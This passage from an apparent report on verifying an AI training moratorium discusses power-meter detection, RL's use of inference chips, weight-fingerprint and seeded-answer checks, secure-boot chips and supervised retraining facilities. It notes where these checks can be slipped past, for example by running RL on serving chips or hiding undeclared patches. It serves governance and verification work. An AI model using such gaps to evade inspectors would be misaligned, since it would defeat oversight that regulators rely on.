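Some permitted work would still look like training to inspectors. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation, in which a model answers thousands of test questions in large batches, may also produce a regular beat. Some tests that a moratorium depends on could therefore trigger the detector, and developers would have to announce them in advance. Permitted fine-tuning is a bigger problem because it is training. In the simulations its cycle is usually slower than that of a large run, but the two ranges overlap. The detector can't reliably identify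 which run a beat comes from or how big that run is.

### Reinforcement learning and serving users

In RL, a model attempts tasks by generating text, just as it would for a customer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, generating these attempts takes most of the running time. The RL system described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generation, so at those maximums 82% of the chips were generating text.

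Generation occupies most of the chips in an RL run but accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP, by the formula used earlier for compute limits. It needs so many chips because a chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory. An inspector who classified each chip by its current activity would correctly label most of an RL cluster as inference, but would badly underestimate the amount of training.

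Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, point out that developers often use the same software to serve customers and to generate attempts at tasks in reinforcement learning (RL). Customers send requests at any time and want quick replies, whereas an RL system has a whole batch of tasks from the start and mainly needs the batch to finish soon. Such a batch could load the hardware more steadily, but a batch of evaluation questions could do the same.

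Companies also have a commercial reason to mix the two kinds of work. They typically keep their RL chips apart from the ones that serve users, sometimes in different data centres, but *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating RL attempts on spare serving chips. If that became common, inspectors couldn't assume that a building full of customer-facing servers was only serving customers.

None of the three detection studies reports an accuracy for RL. A power meter might be able to detect the part of an RL run that adjusts the weights, since Kimpson and colleagues detected every simulated run in which training drew as little as a fifth of the power for AI work. But they did not simulate RL, and in the Beam system the training chips made up slightly less than a fifth of the total.

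A better clue is whether the model's weights change. A deployed model may keep the same weights for weeks, until its developer patches it, while a model in RL is updated repeatedly as it generates attempts. Inspectors who could check which weights a server was using would not need to interpret its power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey Ansari wrote before *Beyond Training*, warns that the line between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for regulation, so inspectors might come to rely more on such checks.

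### Safety retraining and capability retraining

It is hard to tell a training run's purpose from the hardware. One fine-tuning run taught s1.1-32B to reason, and Huang and colleagues later retrained it for safety. Both runs trained a model of the same size on 1,000 examples. A power meter would show each as a short burst of fine-tuning, though the lengths might differ. Chip logs would add temperature and memory use.

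Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal nothing about a company's data or weights, so that lawful users would have less reason to object. As a result, the readings cannot be used to judge what the training is for. More precise readings would not help, because the chips perform the same operations whether an example teaches the model to refuse a request or to solve an equation.

The hardware used in a large RL run could give indirect clues about whether the run is training or maintenance. Coding tasks need ordinary processors to run the model's programs, and many safety runs need a second model to grade the answers. But training an agent to follow instructions while it writes code would need both. An inspector who relied on these clues would probably misclassify the most important repairs, which fix faults in long tasks.

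Hardware checks can still make human judgement more reliable. An evaluator might read a sample of the declared training data and conclude that the run is a genuine repair, even though the company used different data, deliberately or by mistake. If inspectors repeat a random part of the run with the declared data and get nearly the same weights, the evaluator has good reason to believe that the company used that data. Inspectors can then use the chip count and power readings to bound how much undeclared work could have taken place alongside the run.

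### Stricter designs

Inspectors could avoid much of this classification if the rules limited what each data centre was allowed to do. Most of the designs below depend on technology that is unfinished or has not been tested against a hostile government.

#### Data centres that run only registered models

Baker and colleagues describe chips that could enforce such a rule. A feature called secure boot stops a chip from starting without approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which model, code and data it used. In a stronger version, the chip would block any job that broke the rules. A data centre with such chips could be limited to models in the register.

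Some current chips already have some of these features, and AISI has used them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Baker and colleagues think that current chips are likely to have flaws, and that fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

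Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that would hold up against a capable state cheating in secret, an estimate they take from the Center for a New American Security. Less secure versions might be ready within months. They are optimistic that fitting the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one to two years, if governments had already located those chips. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors with continuing physical access.

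#### Confirming which weights are in use

A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that a server is using the registered files to answer customers. Checking the answers gives stronger evidence. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should make the same choices, apart from small differences caused by rounding.

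*DiFR* (2025) describes a test based on this idea. The inspector gives a trusted copy of the registered model the same prompt and seed, and measures how far the server's answer departs from the copy's predictions. Within 300 tokens, the test distinguished models with weights rounded to 4 bits from the originals with an AUC above 0.999, which means that in a random pair it would rank the altered model as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. The test adds no overhead for the provider, and there is a free version for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Checking also takes little computation, because the inspector's computer can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of generating it again token by token, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains.

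Rounding alters almost every weight, however, while a small patch may leave most answers nearly unchanged. To detect an undeclared patch, an inspector would need prompts that the patch was likely to affect. The test also covers only the answers the inspector receives, so the inspector also needs some measure of the server's total work.

Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 tools that Ansari rated, but none was adequate against a technically advanced state that ran the servers itself. A check could therefore be good enough for a regulator inspecting a cooperative company, but not for the United States and China inspecting each other.

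#### One supervised place for retraining

A moratorium could also require developers to do all their retraining in a small facility where inspectors can read the code and data. MIRI's draft would keep large clusters at declared sites and supervise medium-sized runs, but it would allow those runs at any declared site. If retraining were allowed in only one place, any training detected elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The detectors would then only need to detect training, which they do well, and people inside the facility would judge its purpose.

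The facility could be fairly small. If ten developers each had 10^23 FLOP a year for repairs, about 130 H100s running at a quarter of full speed could do all the work. Ten times as many chips would leave room for failed trials and could finish an RL run of 8 × 10^22 FLOP in under three days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those 1,300 chips would cost about $40 million, not counting the building, power or staff.

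That estimate may be too low. The Beam system had about eight times as many chips at its peak, and generation uses chips inefficiently. Evaluators also need to run retraining tests, and a single test of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP would occupy all 1,300 chips for about 16 days.

Security would probably be a greater obstacle than cost. A shared facility would hold the weights of several competing companies, making it an obvious target for thieves and spies. Separate facilities for each company would reduce that risk but require more inspectors. Under a treaty between rival states, both sides would have to trust the facility. Baker and colleagues face the same problem with the small clusters they want for checking declared work, and they include clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of what still has to be built.

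### Work that looks like serving users

These hardware designs could help enforce a ban on large pretraining runs, a rule limiting training to certain sites, and, less securely, a rule limiting servers to registered weights. They could also be used to check how much compute a declared retraining run used. Deciding whether that run was a repair would still require people who can read the data and the scoring program, as well as the comparison with the reference model.

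Some work that a moratorium might restrict never shows up as training. When a registered model writes training data for a weaker one, or designs experiments for the next generation of models, it generates text using its approved weights on an approved server. Its power draw would be that of ordinary inference, and checking its answers would confirm that the weights match the register.

Inspectors could learn of this work only from usage logs, interviews or staff who come forward. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company or government that ordered it.
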